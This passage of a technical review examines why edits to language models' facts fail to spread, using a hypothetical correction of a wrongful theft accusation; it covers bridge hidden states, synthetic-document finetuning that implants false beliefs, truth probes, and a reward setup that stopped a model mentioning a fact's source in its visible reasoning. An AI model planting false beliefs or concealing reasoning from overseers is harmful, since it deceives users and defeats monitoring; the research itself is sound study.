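### Related facts with different gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked at the weights instead of the layers. If the training gradients for two facts point the same way, changing one fact should also change the other. They measure this with

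GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

where q is a question, a is its answer, and x and y are the edited fact and a related one. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a model had only two weights and the gradient for "Who was convicted of the theft?" were (3, 4). If the gradient for a paraphrase were (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96, and a small change along the first gradient would help the answer to the paraphrase almost as much as the answer to the original question. If the gradient for the birthplace question were (−4, 3), the similarity would be 0, and the same change would not affect the answer to it.

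Qin and colleagues calculated GradSim for Cohen and colleagues' test questions, using GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B edited with ROME and MEMIT. GradSim correlated with success on the related questions, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. The results fell into two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to edits that worked and edits that didn't, so part of the correlation may reflect whether the edit itself worked.

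High gradient similarity can also cause errors. The gradients for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" were very similar, and after an edit that made him Syrian, the models completed both with "Syria". They also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient for that wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic".

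When the researchers edited a Chinese-English model in one language and tested it in the other, most similarities were near zero and few answers changed. This matters for Veld because the trial took place in Rotterdam, so people may well ask about it in Dutch. Her editor should test Dutch questions and probably include Dutch training text.

Before making the edit, the editor could use GradSim to help predict which questions on the list the edited model will answer incorrectly. But Qin and colleagues found only a correlation, and they don't offer a way to make the gradients more similar. GradSim also doesn't identify which part of the model's computation fails.

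### A word to say instead of an entity to use

Balesni and colleagues suggested a possible cause that their experiments couldn't test. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To answer a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, it needs to use Hay as an input for recalling the birthplace. A hidden state that is good for producing a name may be poor for recalling facts about the person named.

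*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this idea with small models on synthetic data. The researchers added training examples in which each bridge entity was both the input and the output. The models could then combine facts they had learned separately.

In November 2026, Shi developed the idea into an explanation of why ordinary models can state an edited fact but not use it. Suppose an edit makes a woman a citizen of Japan. Fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Japan" when asked for her country. But to name her country's head of state, the later layers need a hidden state like the one the model has when it reads the word "Japan" in a text. Shi argues that fine-tuning doesn't produce this state.

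Shi first looked for where unedited models use the bridge, using two-hop questions that contain a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by a name. At the end of the phrase, Shi replaced the hidden state at one layer with the same model's state at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B, making this replacement at an early layer, between layers 2 and 10, raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%. When the question contained the country's name, accuracy was 34%. Replacing the state at late layers had little effect.

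To find the layer where this use ends, Shi blocked later tokens from getting information from the bridge, starting at a given layer. Blocking it from layer 24 of 28 onwards left 99% of Qwen2.5's correct answers unchanged, while blocking it from layer 22 onwards left 86% unchanged. Shi calls the range between these limits the reading window. It ended at layer 18 in Llama 3 8B and layer 26 in Qwen3 8B.

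Shi then measured the edited models' hidden states at the bridge within this window. The distance to the new entity's normal hidden state at layer 24 was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE, so both kinds of training moved the bridge state slightly further from the new entity. In more than 60% of the questions, it was still closer to the old one. If Veld's edited model behaves like this, its hidden state for "the person convicted of the theft" still resembles the one for Nora Veld, even though the model outputs "Paul Brandt" when asked directly.

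The best evidence that this causes the failures comes from changing only the bridge. After fine-tuning and other kinds of training, Qwen2.5 correctly completed 21% to 28% of Shi's 213 two-hop questions in a fill-in-the-blank form. Replacing the bridge with the new entity's normal hidden state raised accuracy to 54% or 55%, while inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The models could therefore still do the second step when given the right bridge.

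### Training the bridge directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, builds this repair into fine-tuning by adding the loss term

L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here d is a phrase describing the bridge, such as "the person convicted of the Harbour Fund theft", and h(d) is the edited model's hidden state at the end of d. The target, e, is the unedited model's hidden state at the end of the name in "This is about Paul Brandt". Both come from the layer where the reading window ends. If e were (3, 4) and h(d) were (3, 0), the loss would be 16/25, or 0.64. Moving h(d) to (3, 3) would reduce the loss to 0.04.

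The full loss is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text and w is 3 in the main experiments. L_keep holds the hidden states for three other subjects of the same relation where they were. For Veld's case, these could be the people convicted of three other crimes. The model writes the descriptions itself, and the training includes no two-hop questions.

With this loss, Qwen2.5 7B reached 71% on the 213 questions, compared with 30% for fine-tuning, 27% for CaKE and 54% for the unedited model. The 14B version reached 78%, compared with 61% unedited. Shi also repeated Balesni and colleagues' milder experiment with Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 17% after fine-tuning and 49% with this loss, out of a possible 67% if the model had known the bridge from the question.

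These gains could have come from having any extra target at the bridge. To test this, Shi kept the rest of the method the same and changed only the target:

| Target for the bridge | Accuracy across three models |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at the new entity's name in a neutral sentence | 62–71% |
| Hidden state just before the model copies the name | 49–67% |
| Hidden state with the new fact in the prompt | 25–32% |
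| The name's input vector | 25–27% |
| The vector that makes the model output the name | 22–23% |
| Hidden state for an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

Making the bridge resemble the output worked worse than plain fine-tuning, as Shi's explanation predicts. The state just before copying also leads the model to output the name, but according to Shi it contains the model's normal representation of the entity as well.

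The same measure explains AlphaEdit's uneven results. AlphaEdit changes early layers at the subject's name, so the new entity is in place for much of the reading window. Qwen2.5 answered 58% of the questions correctly when Shi edited only the first fact in a chain, but 9% when Shi edited only the second, whose subject the question never names. An AlphaEdit change keyed to "the Harbour Fund theft" might therefore work for a question about the convicted person's birthplace, while one keyed to "Nora Veld" would probably fail for a question that mentions only "Jonas Veld's sister".

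Across 18 versions of the editing methods on Qwen2.5, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of the window in which the bridge was nearer to the new entity than to the old one. Many of the 18 were variants of LEGIBLE, so they are not independent tests, but the pattern also held between questions for methods that never targeted the bridge.

Facts from ordinary training may have a milder form of the same defect. When Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on facts it had already learned, the model's accuracy on two-hop questions with an unpractised second relation rose from 75% to 89%. Plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

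### Where the explanations conflict

Dai and colleagues agree with Shi that the model can still reason and that its middle layers lack necessary information, but they disagree with Shi about where to find that information. In their experiments, six models recalled at least 97% of the new facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that linked two facts. Copying the hidden state at the first entity's name from one layer to another raised accuracy on these questions to between 18% and 54%. The edited model therefore already contained useful information in its early or late layers that wasn't reaching the middle ones.

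The LRSD method is based on the hypothesis that training stops changing the model too soon, because the loss becomes too small to drive further changes once the model reliably gives the new fact. LRSD adds a loss that pulls a middle layer towards a later layer of the same model. This nearly doubled accuracy on two small Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth on two small Llama models.

In Shi's tests, LRSD scored 11% to 25% on the 213 questions, compared with 30% for plain fine-tuning. Shi suggests that late layers prepare a word for output, so copying them puts the wrong information in the middle layers.

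Differences in what the two sets of experiments taught the models may explain much of this. Dai and colleagues taught both facts in each chain, about genes, drugs and academic papers that the models barely knew. Shi taught one fact, and the bridge was usually something familiar, such as a country. A model has a rich hidden state for "Japan" that LEGIBLE can use as a target. It may have very little for an obscure protein, so the edited model's own later layers could be the best source available.

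Zhang and colleagues' results agree with Shi's in one respect. Zhang's small models began to combine facts when the hidden state for a bridge became the same whichever fact had led to it. But the upper layers of these models often couldn't use that bridge, whereas Shi's pretrained models usually recovered once the bridge was right.

For a correction like Veld's, Shi's account has the strongest support, because replacing the bridge repaired failed answers and the reverse replacement broke correct ones. When Shi put the old entity back into models trained with LEGIBLE, accuracy fell from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. Shi's account is also compatible with the others. A bridge that appears after the reading window is too late to be used, and gradients may differ because stating a name and using it depend on different parts of the model.

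How far it applies to Veld depends partly on how much the model knows about Brandt. If the model recalls almost nothing when given "This is about Paul Brandt", LEGIBLE has a poor target, and the editor would first have to teach the model about him. On a harder test with invented subjects, LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5's accuracy only from 8% to 34%, and from 4% to 21% on the less familiar set. The models in Shi's experiments had at most 14 billion weights, and nearly all of the evidence concerns chains of two facts.

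The edits also all replaced one entity with another. An edit of this kind could change "the person convicted of the Harbour Fund theft" from Veld to Brandt. A denial such as "Nora Veld was not convicted" provides no replacement, and neither does a correction for someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whose supposed crime never happened. Shi didn't test denials, so it is unclear what the bridge should become when nobody fits the description.

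## Judging whether the model believes the correction

A model could answer every two-hop question about Nora Veld correctly and still stop saying she is innocent as soon as a user objected. It could also name Paul Brandt in every answer about the theft, yet treat Veld as a convicted thief when drafting a job reference for her. In either case, the edit would have produced a large patch and left the world model mostly unchanged. More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, so researchers have looked for other signs that a model treats a new fact as true.

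### Is the old fact still there?

The evidence suggests that ROME and MEMIT patch over the old fact rather than replace it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) proposes an explanation for how changing one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, can override a fact even if the model stores it across many layers. The edit adds an amplified signal that makes the model give the new answer and stops the old information from reaching the output, without erasing it.

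The researchers found a mask, covering only a small subset of the weights, that removes the effect of an edit. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depend heavily on the one mechanism the mask disables. This would also explain why He and colleagues so often found the original answer among the most likely next tokens after a ROME edit. If someone corrected Veld's record this way, the accusation would remain in the weights.

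### Belief depth

Fine-tuning on documents changes far more of the model, so it might do better. Slocum and colleagues compared it with other methods by measuring belief depth, their term for how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They chose three signs of belief, drawing on philosophical work, including Daniel Dennett's, about when to attribute beliefs to an agent. The model should use the fact in related tasks and stick to it when challenged, and its hidden states for the fact should resemble those for true statements.

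The first two signs need only conversation with the model. Most of the examples below use the false oven temperature for cakes.

| Test | Example from the study | Version for Nora Veld |
|---|---|---|
| Related task | Write code for a smart oven | Draft a reference for Veld, who is applying to be a treasurer |
| Causal question | What safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Could Veld be a company director in a country that bars convicted thieves? |
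| Rough estimate | What do bakeries spend on maintaining equipment? | How many months has Veld been in paid work since 2018? |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer after a warning that recent training contained a falsehood | The same warning, then "Who stole from Harbour Fund?" |
| Criticism | Find the error in a text that repeats the implanted fact | Find the error in a text that names Brandt as the thief |
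| Debate | Defend the answer for four turns against another model | The other model argues that auditors are well placed to steal |

The causal questions never mention the implanted fact. In the rough estimates, the fact affects the answer only through several steps. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, for example, so bakeries spend more on them. For Veld, a model that still believed she had spent a year in prison would subtract twelve months. The editor should also check that these questions don't appear in the training documents. For example, the documents suggested earlier include a background check, so a question about her criminal record would test memory.

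Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the implanted version of events or the real one. The researchers left out responses that didn't clearly fit either. That is reasonable for answers about cakes, but in Veld's case it would hide a serious failure. The score would omit an ambiguous answer such as "It remains unclear whether Veld was involved", so her editor should count such answers separately.

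### What survived, by method and by type of fact

The researchers tried prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF on the same 24 false facts and the same 70B Llama model. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one for each fact. For AlphaEdit, they split a longer description of the fact into single-sentence edits.

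| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High, except for the most absurd facts | Often gave the fact up |
| AlphaEdit | Low | Low |
| SDF | High, except for the most absurd facts | Kept most facts, but not the most absurd |

For example, in August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the implanted version, they approved it by 52% to 48%. The researchers then told each model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer according to common sense and what it actually believed. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered that voters had defeated it.

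AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the method links a subject to an object and most of these facts are stories with several parts. Slocum and colleagues found that a short edit lacked the context to connect with the others, while a long one made the key that AlphaEdit needs less distinct. Writing many more versions of each edit didn't help consistently. But a correction like Veld's also has several parts, so AlphaEdit would have the same difficulty with it.

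How well SDF worked depended on the type of fact:

| Type | Example of an implanted falsehood | Under challenge | Strict probe, described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The Assad government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Kept | Missed all of them |
| Event within the training period | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Kept | Missed three of five |
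| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often lost | Detected |

The golfer's case is the closest to Veld's. Johnson joined LIV Golf, a rival to the PGA Tour, but in the implanted story he refused $200 million out of loyalty to the Tour. The story contradicts news the model had learned, but not its general knowledge of the world. The same is true of Veld's correction, and implanting facts of this type worked well.

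An editor can estimate in advance how hard a correction will be to implant. Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model two-option questions about each fact and recorded the probability it assigned to the option they planned to implant. That probability predicted later success with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, better than the model's ratings of how plausible the fact was. For Veld, the options would be "Nora Veld" and "Paul Brandt". If the unedited model assigns almost no probability to "Paul Brandt", the correction will probably be harder to implant.

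With the egregious facts, a model could pass one of these tests and fail another for the same fact. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single score for "belief" would hide such differences.

### Pretending, and giving way to evidence

A model that acts as if a fact were true might only be pretending. For comparison, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that the false facts were true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then tested scenarios in which the false answer would cause harm. For subtle errors and for events like Johnson's, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did. The SDF models were therefore doing something other than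 this kind of pretence.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and encouraged it to look for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position on a fact within a single chain of reasoning at most 10% of the time. They suggest that training may never have rewarded models for questioning firmly held facts, in which case a future model could behave differently. The implanted facts also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English. This is more encouraging for Veld's Dutch readers than the earlier results with ROME and MEMIT, where edits made in one language changed few answers in others.

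Evidence had much more effect than argument. When the researchers had a model search the web and the search tool returned a detailed account of the true facts, the model's belief in the implanted version fell substantially. But when the tool returned the false account to a model that had never been trained on it, that model adopted the falsehood to a similar extent for most types of fact. Models seem to follow an authoritative text whether it is true or false.

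Giving way here isn't a fault in itself, because an editor would want later corrections to still work. The danger is that an old article repeating the accusation could make the model believe it again. If Veld's model is part of a product that searches the web, the editor has to test it with such articles in the search results.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses this kind of pressure to look for models that agree with a correction without learning it. The test shows the edited model a passage that reflects its original knowledge, presents the passage as outside evidence, and repeats the question. For Veld, the passage would be the old model's own account of her conviction. If the edited model returned to the accusation, the old association might have survived, but the search results show that the model might also have believed such a passage about anybody. As a control, the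 editor could write a similar false passage about another auditor, whom the model has always described correctly, and check whether the model is more likely to reject it.

### What a truth probe measures

The third sign of belief requires access to the model's hidden states. A truth probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell true statements from false ones by the hidden state at the end of each. In its usual form, it computes

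p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With two dimensions, w = (2, −1) and b = 0, a hidden state of (1.5, 0.5) gives σ(2.5), or 0.92, which the probe counts as true. A hidden state of (−0.5, 1) gives σ(−2), or 0.12, which it counts as false.

Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on layer 35 of the 70B model, with 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a given name is that of a company or a plant. None of the statements concerned the implanted facts. They then gave the probe pairs of answers to the same question. An implanted fact passed only if the probe labelled it true and the original fact false. For Veld, the question could be who was convicted of the Harbour Fund theft. The probe would have to label "Paul Brandt" true and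 "Nora Veld" false, so a model that had merely added Brandt as a second thief would fail.

Facts implanted by SDF usually passed the probe test, except for the most egregiously false ones. So did facts stated in a prompt, even though the prompted models abandoned those facts under questioning. A pass alone is therefore weak evidence of belief, because the probe may detect what the model is treating as true only for that conversation. When the researchers added the warning about false training and ran the probe again, scores fell more for the prompted models than for the SDF models. An editor who uses a probe should also run it while challenging the model on the fact.

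The probe's accuracy also depends on how the statements are worded. When they were written as ordinary chat answers, the probe often rated the false version as more likely to be true, even in the unedited model, probably because it was trained on multiple-choice questions. Before relying on the probe, the editor should check that it correctly labels well-known facts about other people in the same format.

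### A stricter probe, and why detection isn't disbelief

An ordinary probe tests whether an implanted falsehood looks broadly like a truth in the model's hidden states, while the adversarial probe tests whether any single direction in those states separates the two. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that the model already knew. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to tell true statements from false ones, tested it on the topic left out, and repeated this for each of the others.

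The implanted truths prevent the probe from detecting the falsehoods just by recognising material from recent synthetic documents. It has to find something that the falsehoods have and the equally synthetic truths lack. It did so for most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five in Johnson's group. When the researchers removed the implanted truths, the probe detected more of that group, but still largely missed two of them.

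The model may believe a fact even if the probe detects it. A person may remember learning one fact from a newspaper and another at school, and believe both. Someone who could read that difference in the person's brain could sort the facts by source without learning whether the person doubted either one.

To see what their probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many separate features. Some of the strongest features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios, and others to things being normal or conventional. The features related to normality probably reflect the style of the synthetic documents, which contain many expressions of surprise. Training on documents that repeatedly describe Veld's innocence as unexpected could affect the same features, even in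 a model that never again called her a thief.

The facts that escaped the probe could still differ in a more complicated way, because the probe looked for one direction in one layer of a fairly small model.

### Do the neighbouring beliefs move?

Most of these measures concern the implanted fact and the behaviour that depends on it. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to examine related claims. It covered three egregious falsehoods and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. For each falsehood, the author prepared 20 claims that it should make more likely, 20 negations of such claims and 20 unrelated controls. For instance, if astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula.

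The probe was simpler than the one above. Its weights are the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. Trained on statements about what Spanish words mean in English, it reached a mean accuracy of 93.5% on the test sets with the 8B model. After SDF, its output changed as follows:

| Implanted falsehood | Model | Target claim | Related claims | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
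| Wrong way to bake a cake | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The 8B model's cake result looks like a patch, because the target rose sharply while the related claims did not move. The 3B model's related claims moved in the right direction more often, but some of its controls also moved when they should not have, so its apparent consistency may be partly a lack of precision.

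These numbers are not strictly degrees of belief, which should add up to 1 for a claim and its negation. Before any training, the 3B model's related claims about the dwarf planet averaged 0.82 and their negations 0.38, a total of 1.20. Either the model was incoherent from the start or the probe doesn't measure credence, and the study can't show which, so the direction of a shift is more reliable evidence than its size.

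Training on falsehoods also narrowed the gap between the probe's average outputs for plain truths and plain falsehoods in general. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on flight-booking dialogues or truthful conversations left it at 0.88 or 0.89. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so an unusual subject may cause some of the narrowing even without any falsehood.

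Using the same design for Veld would require 20 claims that are more likely to be true if she is innocent, such as that former colleagues would recommend her, along with their negations and some controls. The correction about her would be true and unsurprising, unlike the facts implanted in this study, and that difference alone could change the result.

### When the measure becomes the target

Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to believe any fact placed between markers in its prompt. They counted a success only when the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. Training on just 100 facts gave a 65% success rate on simple questions.

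The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from a middle layer into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly for a false fact between the markers than for a true one.

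The experiment was less successful with a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following what looked like an instruction.

To reduce the citations, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the 8B model for acting on a fact without ever mentioning where it came from. The scores went up, but the two researchers warn that the scores also became less trustworthy, because the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. The reward also covered the model's written reasoning, so researchers could no longer detect this by reading it.

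The warning applies to any correction. If Veld's editor trains a model to keep naming Brandt in debates, a good debate score afterwards shows only that the training worked. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, pulls a hidden state towards a chosen target, so testing how close that state is to the target would prove little. Slocum and colleagues face a mild form of the problem, since they refined SDF on Llama 3 70B, which then had the highest scores. Whoever makes the correction has to keep at least one kind of test out of both the training and the choice between versions.

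### The case against editable beliefs

All this assumes that a language model has beliefs to change. In their critique of model editing, Hase and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this.

A model may be a simulator of many speakers. It learned from text by millions of authors who disagreed, and it became good at continuing each text as its author would. On this view, beliefs belong to whichever speaker the model is imitating. An edit made with one bare sentence doesn't specify whose beliefs should change. The model might describe Veld correctly when writing an encyclopedia entry and still call her a thief when writing an angry forum post.

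A model may instead resemble a database. A database does not aim to be consistent, and if two of its entries conflict, the people who filled it are responsible. An editor who corrected one entry about Veld would then have no reason to expect the others to change too.

Hase and colleagues don't fully accept either view. Companies train chatbots further to give truthful and consistent answers, and some philosophers and computer scientists argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Nobody knows how much effect that training has. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to be consistent, or its tendency to imitate its training text.

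Even if a model has beliefs, it may not have learned how to revise them. The text and human ratings stay fixed during training, so nothing requires the model to take in a new fact and work out what else must change. Editing usually consists of a little more training to predict the next token, and there is no obvious reason why this should trigger rational revision. The critique does find it encouraging that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable. In the SDF experiments, however, the apparent credibility of the sources made no difference.

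It is also unclear whether a model expresses its confidence through the probabilities it gives to words or through what it writes. A model that is 80% confident in Veld's innocence could give the word "innocent" a probability of 80%, or it could always write "She was innocent, I am 80% sure." An edit that raises the probability of the word may leave the stated confidence unchanged, so the editor should check both.

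### A comparison with exact answers

Hase and colleagues tested whether a language model revises its beliefs rationally in the artificial world described earlier, where a person's university affects their likely occupation. They calculated the exact answers from the training text using Bayesian inference.

The calculation gives each possible answer a count of 1, plus 1 for every sentence that supports it. An answer's probability is its share of the total count. If there were only two universities and the text placed someone at the first one eight times, the probabilities would be 9/10 and 1/10. In one version of the test, an edit counts as 1,000 new sentences, so moving this person to the second university would raise its probability to 1001/1010, or about 99%.

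The occupation then follows from a weighted average:

P(politician) = P(politician | first) × P(first) + P(politician | second) × P(second)

If 10% of the first university's graduates and 70% of the second's were politicians, the probability would rise from 16% to about 69%, so a rational agent would change its answer.

The language model did not. In the cases where an edit should have changed the dependent answer, the results were:

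| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact agrees with the Bayesian answer | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact agrees with the Bayesian answer | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in the probability of the dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The model's beliefs about other people hardly changed. Its logical consistency was little better than its probabilistic consistency. For example, after learning that Grace Stone Coates attended a different university, the model didn't accept the same sentence with "is true" added to the end.

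This is a severe result, but the standard suits the artificial world better than the real one. The formula for the occupation leaves out how often the text stated Coates's own occupation, which is correct in a world where occupation depends only on university. In reality, someone who had read many times that she was a film producer would have good reason to still think so after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The model was also tiny, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

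### What each side can still claim

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods differ so much. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned on the new fact itself with LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible, whereas SDF used tens of thousands of documents. The low rank may not have been what limited Hase and colleagues' results, since Slocum and colleagues also tried rank 1 and got strong results after ten passes through the documents. The amount and variety of the text probably mattered more.

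This partly supports the sceptics. The description behind the documents can include a fact's implications, and models trained only on paraphrases of it were much worse at indirect questions. SDF may therefore work partly because another model has already worked out the implications and written them down. The trained model can then learn a consistent set of claims about Veld without revising its existing beliefs.

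The SDF experiments also give some support to the idea of many speakers. In one, researchers trained a model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend that a false fact was true. The model stopped stating the false fact when the instruction was removed, apparently because it had learned the fact as part of a role. Anyone correcting a claim about Veld should avoid training text that tells the model to answer as if she were innocent, and should write the test questions in several voices, including those of a court report and a hostile comment thread.

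But the sceptics can't easily explain why models trained on documents used an implanted fact in code, kept it through a debate and applied it in other languages. Among models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones held such facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. Whether or not this counts as belief, the training changed much more than one answer.

The SDF results don't show whether the model has the right level of confidence in related claims, because the judge only decided which of two versions of events a response fitted. A model could pass every test above and still give Veld a 30% chance of a place on a charity's board when its other answers imply 60%. Running SDF in the artificial world of Hase and colleagues, where the exact probabilities are known, would test this.

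It is also uncertain how well these results apply to Veld, because Slocum and colleagues mostly replaced truths with falsehoods, and Veld's case needs the reverse. Hase and colleagues cite their earlier study, which found that correcting a model's mistaken beliefs was harder than inserting false ones. That study predates SDF, and a true correction has the advantage of agreeing with other facts. Still, the example of Johnson's invented loyalty to the PGA Tour, which shows that a model can adopt a false story about a person, is weaker evidence that a model would give one up.

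## Checking for damage to other people and other facts

An edit about Nora Veld should change some answers that don't use her name, such as one about Jonas Veld's sister. But the same edit can also change answers about people who had nothing to do with the theft. The model might describe a different Nora Veld, a violinist, as an auditor, or say that Paul Brandt was convicted in every theft case. A new false statement about a third person is the same kind of error the edit was meant to remove, and it is harder to catch because that person has no reason to check what the model says.

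### Whom to ask about

Two of Cohen and colleagues' criteria, preservation and relation specificity, protect other facts about the edited subject. Other people need their own questions:

| Group | Test question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Namesake of Veld | Did the violinist Nora Veld ever work as an auditor? | No |
| Namesake of Brandt | Does the schoolteacher Paul Brandt have a conviction for theft? | No |
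| Relative | Did Jonas Veld give evidence at the Harbour Fund trial? | No |
| Colleague | Did Ines Roth report the Harbour Fund theft? | No |
| Same relation | Who was convicted of another well-known theft? | The same person as before |
| Nobody | What did Harbour Fund's second auditor, Anke Terlouw, find? | There was no such person |

Namesakes are probably most at risk from locate-and-edit methods. ROME takes its key from the last token of "Nora Veld", and the violinist's name has the same tokens. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "the economist Nora Veld" received 90% of the edit, and "the violinist Nora Veld" could receive a similar share. The correction about Brandt attaches a theft conviction to a shared name, so the model could say that Brandt's namesake was convicted of theft.

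The editor should ask every question before and after the edit, and check whether the old answers were correct. If the model already described Jonas as taking part in the theft, that answer has to change. The questions should also cover some people chosen at random. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal representations, which may not match what people consider related.

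### Other facts about the same person

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured the damage from ROME in small models whose training facts they controlled completely. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations, and trained GPT-2-type models until they recalled about 99% of the facts. Links between entities were random in one version, while in the other a few entities had many links and most had few, which is closer to real knowledge. They then gave a subject a new object and tested the remaining facts.

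Facts about other subjects with the same relation survived at least 99% of the time. Other facts about the edited subject survived only 17% to 57% of the time, with the lowest rates in the deepest models. Many of the wrong answers were something other than the new object inserted by the edit. In the 12-layer model with realistic links, 75% of the subject's other facts were lost, but the new object became more likely than the right answer for only 18%. An edit to Veld's role in the theft case could therefore make the model give her a new birthplace that the correction never mentions.

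Edits to subjects with many links caused the most damage. The correlation between a subject's number of links and the overall loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94 with realistic links and about 0.3 with random links. The correlation is partly arithmetic, since an edit that mainly harms facts about its own subject can harm more of them when the subject has more. Edits that moved the subject's hidden state further also tended to do more damage, except in the 24-layer model with realistic links.

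Among facts about the same subject, those with a relation similar to the edited one were more likely to be damaged. Veld's occupation and her part in other court cases would be at greater risk than her birthplace. Takahashi and colleagues also report more damage where a fact's answer has many close neighbours in the model's representations, but the differences were small and were reversed in one of the six models.

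The paper explains the contrast between subjects by showing that ROME's change acts more strongly on the edited subject than on others. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the 24-layer model with realistic links, the change was 80% as strong for other subjects, yet the model retained nearly all of their facts. The experiment tested only ROME, and because it gave every name a single token, it can't show how editing a fact about one person affects another with the same surname.

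Correcting a fact can damage a model's other knowledge, though it may do less harm than a false edit. Nishi et al. (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, also used invented facts and found that edits distort how a model represents entities other than the edited one. Even correcting a model's error lowered its accuracy on both related and unrelated facts, and introducing an error did more damage, especially when the new answer was further from the true one. They found similar distortion in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

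### Other people asked about in the same relation

Fine-tuning has a different weakness. Shi took questions that the unedited model answered correctly, made one edit, and counted how many answers were still right. Some questions applied the edited relation to other subjects, which Shi calls neighbours, and others were unrelated to the edit. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Method | Neighbours kept | Unrelated facts kept | Harder two-hop questions answered |
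|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42% | 83% | 30% |
| CaKE | 39% | 82% | 27% |
| LRSD | 16% | 55% | 23% |
| LEGIBLE | 66% | 92% | 71% |
| AlphaEdit | 98% | 99% | 53% |

A single fine-tuned edit therefore broke more than half of the model's correct answers about other subjects in the same relation. The results were worse on Llama 3 8B, where plain fine-tuning kept 26% of those answers, CaKE 25% and LEGIBLE 46%. The problem remained on a larger model, the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, where plain fine-tuning kept 36% and LEGIBLE 56%.

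Part of the damage may come from teaching the model facts that conflict with what it already knows. When Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on facts it had already learned, its accuracy on neighbours fell only from 89% to 77%, though with a different scoring method. Veld's correction is true, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about her, so the larger losses are probably the better guide to the damage it would cause.

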